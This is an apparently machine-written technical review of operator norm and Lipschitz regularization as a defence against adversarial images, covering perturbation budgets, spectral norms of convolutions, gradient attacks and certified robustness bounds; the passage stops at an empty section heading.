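# Operator norm regularization as a defence against adversarial images: what the benchmark experiments show

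## Operator norms, adversarial images and how robustness is scored

Operator norm regularization is a family of methods for training neural networks so that a small change in the input can cause only a limited change in the output. Some researchers use it to improve accuracy on new data or to steady the training process. Others use it as a defence against adversarial images, which are pictures that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that an image classifier gives them the wrong label. The best-known example is in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), where Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy describe their method for altering images. They added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda, and GoogLeNet, a network trained on the ImageNet photograph collection, labelled the result "gibbon".

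Researchers have linked this weakness to operator norms since they first studied adversarial images in deep networks. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) recount that Szegedy and colleagues, who coined the term "adversarial example", treated a network as a chain of operators, bounded how much the chain could amplify a perturbation, and found that the bounds were large. An obvious remedy is to keep these bounds small during training. Researchers have tried this mostly on small images: the handwritten digits of MNIST, the photographed house numbers of SVHN, and the 32 × 32 colour images of CIFAR-10 (10 classes) and CIFAR-100 (100 classes).

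### The attacker's budget

Replacing an entire image can change a classifier's output, so a robustness test has to limit how much the image may change. This limit is the perturbation budget, ε, and it must be specified with a norm, which measures the size of a change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values.

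Three attack budgets are common on CIFAR-10, with pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1. ℓ∞ attacks can usually change every value by up to 8/255, or eight of the 255 brightness steps. ℓ2 attacks usually have a budget of 0.5. Papers that prove robustness mathematically usually report results at an ℓ2 budget of 36/255, about 0.14.

The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 tests permit different sets of changes, and neither set contains the other. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. Changing each by 8/255, as the ℓ∞ budget allows, produces a change with a Euclidean length of about 1.74, more than three times the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. With that ℓ2 budget, an attacker can change a single number by half its range, which the ℓ∞ budget forbids.

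The pixel scale matters just as much. Gouk, Frank and colleagues (2018), in *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity*, rescaled their images to run from −1 to 1, which doubles the numerical size of any visible change compared with the 0-to-1 scale. Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018), in *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization*, set their ℓ2 budget at 5% of the average length of an image, or about 2.44 on CIFAR-10. Their pixels must have been on a scale other than 0 to 1, because that budget implies an average image length near 49, and a pure white image on the 0-to-1 scale has a length of only 55. Their budget is therefore not directly comparable with the usual 0.5.

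### What an operator norm measures

A layer of a neural network multiplies its input by a matrix W of weights, adds a constant vector, and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function. The constant cancels when one compares two inputs, so what happens to a perturbation v depends on W. The operator norm of W is the largest factor by which it can stretch any input:

‖W‖ = max over v ≠ 0 of ‖Wv‖ / ‖v‖

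The value of the operator norm depends on the norms used to measure v and Wv. Take the matrix W with rows (2, 1) and (0, 1). In the ℓ1 norm, which adds up absolute values, the operator norm is the largest column sum of absolute entries. Both columns sum to 2, so it is 2. In the ℓ∞ norm, it is the largest row sum of absolute entries, here 3, attained by the input (1, 1), which W maps to (3, 1). In the ℓ2 norm, it is the largest singular value, also called the spectral norm, here √(3 + √5), or about 2.29. The input and output can also be measured in different norms. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, use this general version, which suits an attacker whose budget is in ℓ∞ while the defender measures the output in ℓ2. For the example matrix, that mixed norm is √10, or about 3.16.

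Row and column sums take little computation. Practitioners estimate the spectral norm of a large matrix by power iteration, which multiplies a starting vector by W, multiplies the result by the transpose of W, rescales, and repeats. Each round turns the vector further towards the direction that W stretches most. The example matrix sends (1, 0) to (2, 0), a stretch of 2. Multiplying by the transpose gives (4, 2), which rescales to (2, 1). W sends (2, 1) to (5, 1), a stretch of √26/√5, or about 2.280. One more round gives the direction (5, 3) and a stretch of 2.288, which matches the true value to three decimals.

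All of these estimates lie below the true norm. Gouk and colleagues point out that power iteration gives an underestimate when it has not converged, because the stretch in any one direction cannot exceed the largest stretch. It converges slowly when the two largest singular values are close together. The error is tolerable in a regularizer but not in a proof of robustness.

The corresponding quantity for a whole network is the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of output change to input change over all pairs of inputs. One can also ask for the largest ratio near a particular image, the local Lipschitz constant, which may be far smaller. Computing the global constant exactly is NP-hard, but a bound is easy, because stretch factors multiply along a chain of layers:

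Lipschitz constant of the network ≤ product of the Lipschitz constants of its layers

The bound can be very loose. If one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse, each has spectral norm 2, so the product of the norms is 4, but together the layers leave every input unchanged.

### Where control can act

Most of the early methods act on the weights of each layer, whatever the data. Yoshida and Miyato (2017), in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, added a penalty to the usual training objective. With K training images xᵢ and labels yᵢ, a loss L, and σ(Wₗ) for the spectral norm of layer l, they minimized

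(1/K) Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + (λ/2) Σₗ σ(Wₗ)²

The number λ sets how strongly the penalty counts against the fit to the data, and Yoshida and Miyato set it to 0.01. The gradient of the penalty for one layer is λσuvᵀ, where u and v are the output and input directions of greatest stretch, so the penalty shrinks the layer in that direction and leaves orthogonal directions unchanged. Ordinary weight decay penalizes the sum of all squared singular values, so it shrinks every direction. Because the weights change little between updates, Yoshida and Miyato found that one round of power iteration per update was enough, starting from the previous update's vector. They aimed to improve accuracy on unseen images, not resistance to an attacker.

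Gouk and colleagues object that the penalty is a sum of squared layer norms, whereas the Lipschitz bound is a product of the norms. The objection has limited force because a small sum of squares forces a small product. A more practical difficulty is that choosing λ does not set a particular bound, because training settles wherever the loss and the penalty balance.

A hard limit avoids this. Miyato and colleagues introduced spectral normalization in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) to train image generators. It divides each weight matrix W by its estimated spectral norm, σ(W). For classifiers, Farnia and colleagues divide only when the norm exceeds a cap β, replacing W by W / max(1, σ(W)/β), and they report faster training. Gouk and colleagues apply the same formula after each update, using the ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ norm.

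Division shrinks all the singular values of a matrix, including the small ones. *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* (Sedghi, Gupta and Long, 2018) instead uses clipping, which lowers only the singular values above the cap. The example matrix has singular values of 2.29 and 0.87. With a cap of 1, division changes them to 1 and 0.38, while clipping changes them to 1 and 0.87. Both results satisfy the cap, but the clipped layer retains more of the signal in its weaker direction.

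Capping the norms of the weight matrices does not by itself limit how much the network can amplify a change to its input. Common activation functions and max pooling do not amplify changes, so they add no factor to the product of layer norms. A residual block, which adds its input back to its output, has a Lipschitz bound of one plus the product for the layers inside it. Batch normalization, which rescales each channel by its typical spread and then by a learned factor γ, contributes a factor equal to the largest ratio of |γ| to standard deviation in any channel. If γ is unconstrained, it can restore the amplification that the cap removed. Consistent with this, Sedghi and colleagues clipped the norm of every convolution in a 32-layer residual network with batch normalization from between 2.5 and 2.8 to 0.1, and its error on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images rose only from 6.2% to 6.7%.

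A regularizer can also constrain the whole network at particular images. In a network of ReLU units, which pass positive values on and replace negative ones with zero, the units active at an image x determine a single matrix, the Jacobian J(x). For small enough changes to x, the change in the network's output is exactly J(x) times the change in x. Roth and colleagues penalize the spectral norm of this matrix at each training image, adding (λ/2)·σ(J(x))² to the loss. They compute the norm by power iteration through the entire network, with one forward and one backward pass per iteration.

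The case for penalizing the Jacobian at the training images, rather than the operator norms of the layers, is that an ideal classifier would be nearly constant within each class and change abruptly in the empty space between classes. Those abrupt changes would give it a very large global Lipschitz constant, even though its local constant would be tiny at every real image. A global penalty would therefore penalize it for how it behaves where there are no images. The drawback of the Jacobian penalty is that a small Jacobian at the training images is evidence only about those images and their immediate surroundings, whereas a limit on the layers holds for every input, including test images. The Jacobian penalty also takes more compute, about as much as adversarial training, because it needs its own passes for every image. The layer penalty needs only one quick estimate per update for the whole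 batch.

The remaining option is to choose an architecture that always satisfies the bound. The optimizer adjusts free parameters θ, and a formula converts them into weights whose spectral norm is always at most 1. One such formula in the tutorial by Brau and colleagues is the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ, which is always an orthogonal matrix, one that preserves every Euclidean length. In two dimensions it is a rotation by an angle learned in training. If all the other parts of the network satisfy the same limit, the network is 1-Lipschitz throughout training. Penalties that favour orthogonal weights, as in the Parseval networks of 2017, bring the matrices close to orthogonal but don't guarantee that they are.

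### The true norm of a convolution

Image classifiers rely on convolutional layers, but several published methods controlled a number other than the spectral norm of these layers. A convolution slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across the image and computes the same weighted sum at each position. This is a linear map, so it has a matrix and a spectral norm, but for 64 channels of 32 × 32 values the matrix has 65,536 rows and as many columns. Yoshida and Miyato avoided using this large matrix by rearranging the kernel into a small one, with one row for each output channel, and penalizing the small matrix's norm instead.

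The small matrix describes the layer's effect on one patch of the image, but patches overlap, and with a 3 × 3 kernel a pixel can belong to nine of them. Suppose the kernel has one channel and all nine weights equal 1. The small matrix is then a row of nine ones, and its spectral norm is 3. But if the layer wraps around at the edges, its true norm is 9, because an image of constant brightness produces outputs that are all nine times the input.

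The small matrix's norm can underestimate the true norm but never overestimate it. If an image of norm 1 is blank except for the one patch that the small matrix stretches most, the output at that position alone reaches the small matrix's norm, so the true norm is at least that large. For a k × k kernel, it can be up to k times larger. Ten layers of 3 × 3 convolutions, each with its small matrix's norm capped at 1, could therefore have a product bound as high as 3¹⁰, about 59,000, instead of the 1 the designer expected.

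The norm depends on the stride, the number of pixels the kernel moves between outputs, because stride changes how much the patches overlap. For the kernel of ones, a stride of 2 lowers the norm from 9 to 5. At a stride of 3 the patches no longer overlap, and the norm is 3, the same as for the rearranged kernel. Padding has a smaller effect in this case. Replacing wrap-around with zeros around a 32 × 32 image lowers the norm from 9 to 8.95.

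Sedghi and colleagues found a fast, exact way to compute a layer's singular values when the convolution wraps around at the edges and has stride 1. A Fourier transform of the kernel gives one small matrix per spatial frequency, with as many rows and columns as there are channels, and the singular values of these matrices together are those of the layer. Most practical layers pad with zeros, so the method only approximates their singular values. *Asymptotic Singular Value Distribution of Linear Convolutional Layers* (2020) proposes a correction. Gouk and colleagues and Farnia and colleagues use a more general method. They run power iteration with the convolution and its transpose in place of the matrix products, which accounts for the layer's actual stride and padding.

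Gouk and colleagues compared the norm of the rearranged kernel with the norm of the true convolution matrix on randomly chosen kernels and found them very different every time. *On regularization for a convolutional kernel in neural networks* (2019) also notes that several earlier methods constrained the rearranged kernel with no clear effect on the true matrix. Miyato and colleagues' normalization used the same rearrangement, and Farnia and colleagues found in a direct comparison that it fails to control the norms of convolutional layers and generalizes worse. The tutorial by Brau and colleagues says that Miyato's method divides by the norm of the true convolution, but the two groups that examined the method closely in 2018 contradict this. The distinction may not matter for ordinary accuracy, since Sedghi and colleagues got the same best CIFAR-10 accuracy when they clipped the rearranged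 kernel instead of the true matrix. But any figure for how far a perturbation can grow is invalid if it is calculated from the rearranged kernel.

### Attacks, and training against them

To test a defence, researchers look for perturbations within the budget that change the label. Most attacks use the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives, for each pixel, the direction of change that makes the correct label less likely. The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, takes one step of full size:

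x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The fast gradient sign method moves every pixel value up or down by exactly ε, according to the sign of the loss gradient. If the loss were a linear function of the pixels, no other perturbation within the same ℓ∞ budget could increase it more. The method takes little computation and often fools an undefended network. In the 2014 paper that introduced it, one network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. But as Carlini and Wagner stress in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), the method was designed to be fast, not to find the best perturbation. Where the loss curves within the budget, its single long step can miss an adversarial image that a search with several smaller steps would find.

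Projected gradient descent, or PGD, is such a search. It starts at a random point within the budget, takes many small steps of size α, and after each one applies a projection Π that brings the image back inside the budget:

xₖ = Π( xₖ₋₁ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₖ₋₁, y)) )

In ℓ∞ the projection trims each pixel value to within ε of the original. For an ℓ2 budget, the attacker divides the gradient by its length instead of taking signs. Attacks called "PGD" can differ in strength. Farnia and colleagues used 15 steps of 2ε/15 each, and an attack with more steps or several random starts may succeed where theirs failed. The Carlini-Wagner attack, from the 2016 paper, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, rather than working within a fixed budget. It minimizes the size of the change plus a weighted term that is lower when a wrong class has the highest score.

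The same search can serve the defender. Adversarial training, in the form that Madry and colleagues set out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), chooses the weights to minimize the loss on the worst perturbed version of each training image:

minimize over weights the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y) ]

In practice, PGD approximately solves the inner problem, and the network then trains on the perturbed images as if they were ordinary ones. Because PGD may miss the true maximum, this procedure minimizes a lower bound on the worst-case loss and does not guarantee robustness. It is nevertheless the standard defence against which others are compared.

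### Three accuracies

What one would like to know about a defended network is its robust accuracy: the share of test images that it classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Computing this exactly is intractable for networks of useful size, so researchers approach it from two sides. An attack gives attacked accuracy, the share of images still classified correctly after that attack. A proof, for example one from a Lipschitz bound, gives certified accuracy, the share of images for which no perturbation within the budget can produce a wrong label. Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026), in *LiST*, state how the three relate:

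certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ attacked accuracy

Suppose that, out of 1,000 test images, a proof certifies 620 as robust and 700 survive PGD. Robust accuracy is then between 62% and 70%. The 80 images that survive PGD without being certified may be robust, with a proof too weak to show it, or they may have adversarial versions that PGD did not find. A better proof can only raise the lower bound, and adding a stronger attack, such as the standard ensemble AutoAttack, can only reduce the upper bound. Without a proof, the lower bound is zero, so an accuracy of 70% under attack is compatible with no robustness at all. This is a real possibility when a defence makes gradients uninformative, a fault known as gradient masking.

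Attacked accuracy is guaranteed to be at least as high as certified accuracy only when both are measured on the same network, test images and budget. Certified accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 36/255 and attacked accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 do not bound the same quantity. Even within ℓ2, attacked accuracy at a budget of 0.5 can be lower than certified accuracy at 36/255, because the attacker is allowed a perturbation more than three times as large.

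## What a small norm guarantees in theory, and what it does not

A classifier computes a score for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. To change the prediction, an attacker has to close the gap between the top score and another one, and the Lipschitz constant limits how much of the gap a perturbation of a given size can close. A norm bound can therefore prove robustness, but the proof needs a large gap as well as a small norm. Several arguments for and against norm regularization are flawed because they rely on the norm alone.

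### The guaranteed radius

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved the guarantee for networks with any number of classes. Write F(x) for the list of scores, taken before the softmax step that turns them into probabilities, and L for the network's Lipschitz constant in ℓ2. By the definition of L, a perturbation δ satisfies

‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖₂ ≤ L‖δ‖₂

Suppose the perturbation lowers the top score by a and raises a rival's score by b. Both are entries in the change of the score list, so a² + b² is at most L²‖δ‖₂². Under that limit, a + b is largest when a and b are equal, and it then comes to √2·L‖δ‖₂. The gap cannot shrink by more than this, so the predicted class stays the same whenever

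‖δ‖₂ < (top score − runner-up score) / (√2 L)

If L is 1 and the gap is 0.5, the guaranteed radius is 0.5/1.414, or 0.354. With pixel values between 0 and 1, that is about 90/255. At the same L, covering an ℓ2 budget of 36/255 requires a gap of 0.2, and covering a budget of 0.5 requires a gap of 0.71.

The factor √2 applies only to ℓ2. In the general version that Brau and colleagues state, with inputs and scores both measured in ℓp, the factor is 2^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1. In ℓ∞ it is 2, because the top score can fall by the full L‖δ‖∞ while the rival's rises by the same amount. For a two-class network with a single score f(x), whose sign decides the class, the guaranteed radius is |f(x)|/L, without the extra factor.

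Tsuzuku and colleagues also give a version that can be sharper, using the final layer's weight vectors wᵢ and wⱼ for the two classes. If the layers before the last have Lipschitz constant L′, the gap between classes i and j shrinks by at most L′‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖₂‖δ‖₂. For example, suppose a two-class network has L′ = 1, a gap of 0.5, and weight vectors of length 1 that are 60° apart. Their difference has length 1, so the guaranteed radius is 0.5. The general formula, with the final layer's spectral norm of 1.22 as L, gives a radius of only 0.289.

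All of these radii are lower bounds on the distance from the image to the decision boundary, where two classes tie. They do not show whether the prediction is correct. As Brau and colleagues point out, a network that is confidently wrong about an image stays wrong under any perturbation smaller than the radius. In the extreme case, a network that ignores its input has a Lipschitz constant of 0 and no perturbation can change its answer, but it classifies only one in ten CIFAR-10 images correctly.

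### Rescaling the scores

A network with L = 10 and a gap of 5 at some image has a guaranteed radius of 0.354 there. Dividing all its scores by 10 reduces L to 1 and the gap to 0.5, so the radius is still 0.354. The class with the highest score stays the same for every input, so accuracy and robust accuracy don't change either. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) give the general result in *Pay attention to your loss*, where they show that dividing any network's scores by its Lipschitz constant produces a 1-Lipschitz function with the same decision boundary and the same robustness. One therefore can't judge a network's robustness from L without comparing it with the gap.

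A penalty on layer norms can reduce those norms without making the network any harder to attack. In a ten-layer ReLU network, multiplying every weight matrix by 0.794, and adjusting the biases to match, divides all the scores by 10 but leaves the decision boundary unchanged. Each layer's norm falls by about 21%, the sum of squared norms by 37%, and the product of the norms by 90%.

This shrinkage raises the training loss on correctly classified images, even though the decisions stay the same. For two classes, the usual cross-entropy loss on such an image is ln(1 + e^(−gap)), which is 0.007 for a gap of 5 and 0.474 for a gap of 0.5. Without a penalty, training can keep lowering this loss by making the gap larger. Béthune and colleagues prove that if training drives the average cross-entropy towards zero, the Lipschitz constant must go to infinity. Their simplest example has two training points,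 at −1 and +1 on a line. With the score wx, raising w from 1 to 10 cuts the loss at each point from 0.313 to 0.00005, but the boundary stays at 0, a distance of 1 from each point. They saw similar growth in a convolutional network on MNIST, where the spectral norm of the weights increased fivefold over 25 passes through the data while accuracy on held-out images stayed around 99%.

A limit on L can still move the boundary. Once a network reaches the limit, it cannot widen the gaps between its scores by scaling them up. To lower the loss further, it has to separate the classes better, and one way to do that is to move the boundary away from the training images. How strongly training favours this depends on the temperature τ, a number that multiplies the scores inside the loss and that most software sets to 1. Multiplying the scores by τ affects the loss in the same way as multiplying the permitted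 L by τ, so a limit that is strict at τ = 1 may hardly matter at τ = 100. The same reported limit, such as "L = 1", may therefore have constrained training much more in one paper than in another.

Tsuzuku and colleagues designed their training method around the ratio instead. They choose a target radius c and add √2·c·L to the score of every wrong class before computing the loss. The correct class then has the highest score only if its original lead exceeds √2·c·L, which is the condition for a guaranteed radius of c. Dividing all scores by 10 doesn't help, because it divides both the lead and L by 10. They acknowledge that if c is too large, the best solution is a constant function.

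### How loose the product bound is

Practitioners usually use the product of the layer constants as the value of L in the radius formula. If the product overestimates L by some factor, the guaranteed radius shrinks by the same factor. The product is too large partly because successive layers stretch different directions most, as in the earlier two-layer example.

ReLU units also make the product of the layers' spectral norms a loose bound. *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (Huster, Chiang and Chadha, 2018) illustrates this with the absolute value function, which a small network can compute as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The first layer turns x into the pair (x, −x), and the last layer adds the two ReLU outputs. Each layer has a spectral norm of √2, so the product is 2. But the slope of |x| is never steeper than 1, because one of the two units is always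 off, while the product bound allows for both being on at once.

Tsuzuku and colleagues measured how much this matters in a small MNIST network. They compared the radius from the product bound with the radii from estimates of the true global constant and of the local constant near each image, and with the size of the perturbation found by DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that alters the label. In an ordinarily trained network, replacing the product with the estimated global constant enlarged the radius by a factor of 39.9. Using the local constant instead of the global one enlarged it by only a further factor of 1.13, and DeepFool's perturbation was 1.82 times as large as the local radius. The median radius guaranteed by the product bound was 0.012, while DeepFool's median perturbation had a length of 0.97.

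The estimates of the true constants use the largest gradients found, so they can be too low but not too high. The factor of 39.9 may therefore overstate how loose the product is, but it is still large enough to make the proof nearly useless for that network.

Training can make the bound tighter, however. When Tsuzuku and colleagues trained the same architecture with their handicap, the three factors fell to 1.42, 1.02 and 1.15, and the median guaranteed radius rose to 1.02, slightly more than the size of the perturbation that typically defeated the ordinary network. The product bound was part of the training objective, so training favoured weights for which the bound was nearly exact.

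In an adversarially trained network, by contrast, DeepFool's perturbations were more than 2.4 times as large as the estimated local constants guaranteed. A network can evidently resist an attack better than even a local Lipschitz measurement suggests. Better formulas also help. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) derives a bound that is provably better than the plain product and can be used in training, though the paper notes that any global constant can be conservative.

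### Robust networks with large norms

The usual argument for penalizing layer norms is that large norms make the global Lipschitz constant large, which makes the local constant near the images large, so scores change sharply there and small perturbations change the label. *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness* (Liang and Huang, 2021) gives a counterexample to each of the first two steps.

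Liang and Huang prove that a ReLU network can have arbitrarily large norms in all its layers and a Lipschitz constant of 0, so large layer norms do not imply a large global constant. In their proof, each layer multiplies every coordinate by its own number, and at least one of any two consecutive layers multiplies a given coordinate by 0. For instance, one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 1,000 and the second by 0, and the next does the reverse. The product of the two norms is a million, but the output is always 0.

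That network is useless as a classifier, but the same cancellation can occur in a useful one. If we add a third coordinate that is never negative and that both layers multiply by 1, the two layers pass it on unchanged. Their joint Lipschitz constant is then 1, but the product of their norms is still a million.

Liang and Huang prove that a network can have perfect robust accuracy and an arbitrarily large global Lipschitz constant, which is an argument against inferring the local constant from the global one. The proof assumes that any two data points from different classes are more than 2ε apart, where ε is the attacker's budget. The regions that the attacker can reach from the two classes then do not overlap, so a function can be constant on each region and take a different value for each class. A large enough network can approximate that function closely. To make the Lipschitz constant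 large, Liang and Huang add a very steep step to the function where there are no data. All the data and their neighbourhoods lie inside the cube of values from 0 to 1, and the step is just beyond the point where every coordinate equals 3.

Liang and Huang defend the assumption by arguing that if a perturbation within a reasonable budget never changes the label a person would give, no picture can be within reach of two classes, since it would need two labels. They also cite measurements by Yang and colleagues (2020), who found that the CIFAR-10 training and test images are separated by much more than the usual budgets require. That doesn't prove that all possible images of the ten classes are separated, as the dataset has only 60,000 images, and training may not find a robust network even if one exists. Neither gap affects the logical point, which requires only that one robust network with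 a large constant exists.

The example looks contrived because its steep step lies outside the pixel range, where no image could reach it. For a classifier that picks the highest score, the rescaling argument leads to the same conclusion without such a step. If a robust network's scores vary with the input, multiplying them by 1,000 makes its Lipschitz constant 1,000 times larger, even near the images, without changing its robustness. Liang and Huang could not use this argument because their classifier outputs a single number and predicts the class whose label is nearest to it, which fixes the scale of the output.

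The two propositions show that small norms are not necessary for robustness, so large layer norms, or even a large global constant, are no evidence that a network is fragile. A small constant is still sufficient when the gap is large, by the definition of a Lipschitz constant. The propositions do not establish whether penalizing norms helps in practice, which Liang and Huang tested separately on CIFAR-10.

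### Moving a guarantee from ℓ2 to ℓ∞

As *Optimal estimates for the ℓᵖ-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (2025) notes, the ℓ∞ constant is typically the one of interest for images, but most Lipschitz guarantees use ℓ2. An ℓ2 guarantee also gives an ℓ∞ guarantee if its radius is large enough to cover every perturbation the ℓ∞ budget allows. With d input values and a budget of ε, these perturbations form a cube around the image whose corners, the farthest points from its centre, are at an ℓ2 distance of ε√d. The ℓ2 radius must therefore be at least ε√d.

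For CIFAR-10, √d is about 55.4. An ℓ2 proof that covers the corners of the usual 8/255 cube, at a distance of 1.74, needs a gap of 2.46 when L = 1. In the other direction, one divides by 55.4:

| Guaranteed ℓ2 radius | ℓ∞ radius it implies on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| 36/255 (0.141) | 0.65/255 |
| 90/255 (0.354) | 1.63/255 |
| 0.5 | 2.30/255 |
| 1.74 | 8/255 |

The usual radius of 36/255 therefore corresponds to less than one brightness step in ℓ∞. Digital images store brightness in whole steps, so this guarantee doesn't cover changing every value by one step. It does cover changing any 1,295 of the 3,072 values by one step, or any 20 by eight steps.

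The ℓ2 proof implies these figures. A particular network may resist larger ℓ∞ perturbations than its proof covers, but an ℓ2 proof gives no reason to expect this. Liang and Huang attacked a published CIFAR-10 network whose convolutions are orthogonal, which controls its ℓ2 constant, and only 8.4% of its predictions survived AutoAttack at 8/255 in ℓ∞.

On MNIST, which has 784 input values, converting a radius from ℓ2 to ℓ∞ divides it by 28. Tsuzuku and colleagues designed their method for ℓ2, and their median radius of 1.02 becomes 0.036 in ℓ∞. They acknowledge that Kolter and Wong's competing method, designed for ℓ∞, proved robustness at 0.1 in that norm for more than 94% of the images on the same architecture. Converting that result to ℓ2 makes it look weak too, because the largest ℓ2 ball inside a cube that extends 0.1 in each direction has a radius of only 0.1.

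An alternative is to bound the ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant directly, from the row sums of each layer's matrix. Controlling the spectral norms is a poor substitute, although Liang and Huang argue that ℓ∞ and spectral norms serve the same purpose because each bounds the other up to a factor. That factor can be large. For a layer with n inputs, the ℓ∞ norm can be √n times the spectral norm, which is 256 times for 65,536 inputs, and a bound that multiplies the layers' norms can include such a factor for every layer.

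### Can a norm-limited network draw any boundary?

Even if robust classifiers with small Lipschitz constants exist, networks with a small computed bound may not be able to represent them. Huster and colleagues argued in 2018 that the networks of the time could not represent them well enough. Béthune and colleagues quote Huster and colleagues' statement that Lipschitz-based methods "suffer from some representational limitations" as a misconception, but the two papers contradict each other less than this suggests.

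Huster and colleagues prove that if images of different classes are always more than c apart, some function with a Lipschitz constant of 2/c classifies every image correctly under any perturbation smaller than c/2. The function equals 1 or −1 at each image, depending on its class, and moves steadily to 0 at a distance of c/2. They report that 95% of CIFAR-10 images are at least 0.392 in ℓ∞ from the nearest image of another class. Half that distance is 50/255, about six times the perturbation size usually allowed.

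Béthune and colleagues prove a related result for boundaries of any shape. For any division of the images into two closed sets, the signed distance to the boundary is a 1-Lipschitz score that produces exactly that division. The guaranteed radius for this score equals the distance to the boundary, rather than only being a lower bound on it.

Huster and colleagues study ReLU networks whose Lipschitz constant is bounded by the product of the layer norms. They follow a network's output along a straight line through the input space and add the sizes of all the changes in its slope to the absolute values of its slopes at the two far ends. They prove that in ℓ∞ this total is at most twice the product bound. For |x|, the slope changes by 2 and has absolute value 1 at each end, so the total is 4 and no ReLU network can compute |x| with a product bound below 2. A function that zigzags between slopes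 of 1 and −1 with ten turns has a total of 22, so it needs a product bound of at least 11, although its Lipschitz constant is 1.

They extend this limit to ℓ2 by claiming that a matrix's spectral norm never exceeds its ℓ∞ norm. This is false, since the column (1, 1) has an ℓ∞ norm of 1 and a spectral norm of √2. But for |x|, a different argument rules out a product of layer norms equal to 1 in ℓ2. If no layer has a norm above 1 and the output's slope is always 1 or −1, no step can shrink a perturbation. A ReLU unit that is off removes its share of the perturbation, so every unit that carries any of it must be on, whether x is positive or negative. The network would then have the same slope on both sides of zero, whereas the slope of |x| changes from −1 to 1.

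The limit therefore comes from the activation function. In *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation*, Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) replaced ReLU with GroupSort, which sorts the values within small groups without deleting any. To compute |x|, a first layer produces the pair (x/√2, −x/√2), GroupSort puts the larger value first, and a last layer subtracts the smaller from the larger and divides by √2. Both layers have a spectral norm of 1, and the product bound is exact.

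*Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks* (Tanielian and Biau, 2020) compared GroupSort networks with unconstrained ReLU networks. The ReLU networks fitted clean data slightly better, but on noisy data they overfitted, reaching a Lipschitz constant of nearly 2.7. The GroupSort networks did not overfit in this way.

Béthune and colleagues define their 1-Lipschitz networks with GroupSort, and they concede that ReLU versions lack expressive power. Their claim is also about boundaries, whereas Huster and colleagues were concerned with the size of the guarantee. A classifier that uses the sign of |x| − 1 shows the difference. The point x = 3 is 2 from the boundary, but a ReLU network with a product bound of 2 guarantees a radius of only 1 there. Halving the network's output lowers the bound to 1 and keeps the boundary, but the score at x = 3 also halves, so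 the guaranteed radius is still 1. ReLU networks can thus draw the boundary under any norm limit, as Béthune and colleagues say, but here they guarantee only half of the actual distance, as Huster and colleagues would predict.

The same distinction weakens Liang and Huang's argument that a global limit may hurt accuracy. Their example is about predicting a number, where scale matters. No 1-Lipschitz function can closely fit 1/x between 0.5 and 1, because the slope reaches 4 in magnitude. A classifier, however, can divide its scores by 4 without changing its decisions.

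The main disagreement is about why norm-limited networks perform poorly in practice. Huster and colleagues penalized the product bound in MNIST networks and found that strengthening the penalty eventually stopped enlarging the certified region and reduced ordinary accuracy on both training and test images. Adding layers helped little. They concluded that the networks were underfitting and needed more expressive power. In support, they trained a network using a tighter bound that treats two layers jointly. This network did better on MNIST, and its slope varied more than the product bound would have permitted.

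Béthune and colleagues attribute much of the low accuracy of 1-Lipschitz networks to the loss. They trained a 1-Lipschitz network to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 training images with random labels, so the constraint does not prevent complicated boundaries. After they tuned the temperature or the margin in the loss, a small 1-Lipschitz network reached 88.2% on held-out CIFAR-10 images. These results show that the constraint itself does not rule out high accuracy, but they don't refute Huster and colleagues' argument, because neither figure measures how far the images are from the boundary. In Béthune and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, the settings that raised ordinary accuracy lowered robust accuracy.

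Neither theory explains how a network would learn a wide margin that holds for new images. Huster and colleagues say that the function in their existence proof would probably generalize poorly. Béthune and colleagues prove that 1-Lipschitz classifiers with a fixed margin generalize, given enough training data, because the family of such classifiers has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of points it can label in every possible way. But for a margin of 36/255 and inputs that fill the CIFAR-10 pixel cube, their lower bound on the VC dimension exceeds 10^6,000. Real images occupy a tiny part of the cube, so the relevant number must be far smaller, but we can't tell from the theorem whether 50,000 training images are enough.

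## Early and small-scale tests with one-step, short or black-box attacks

The simplest test of whether norm control makes a network harder to fool is to train the same network with and without it and attack both. The first researchers to do this used attacks that took either one gradient step or about a hundred. Several later studies are small, or use an attack based only on the network's predicted labels.

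### The spectral norm penalty

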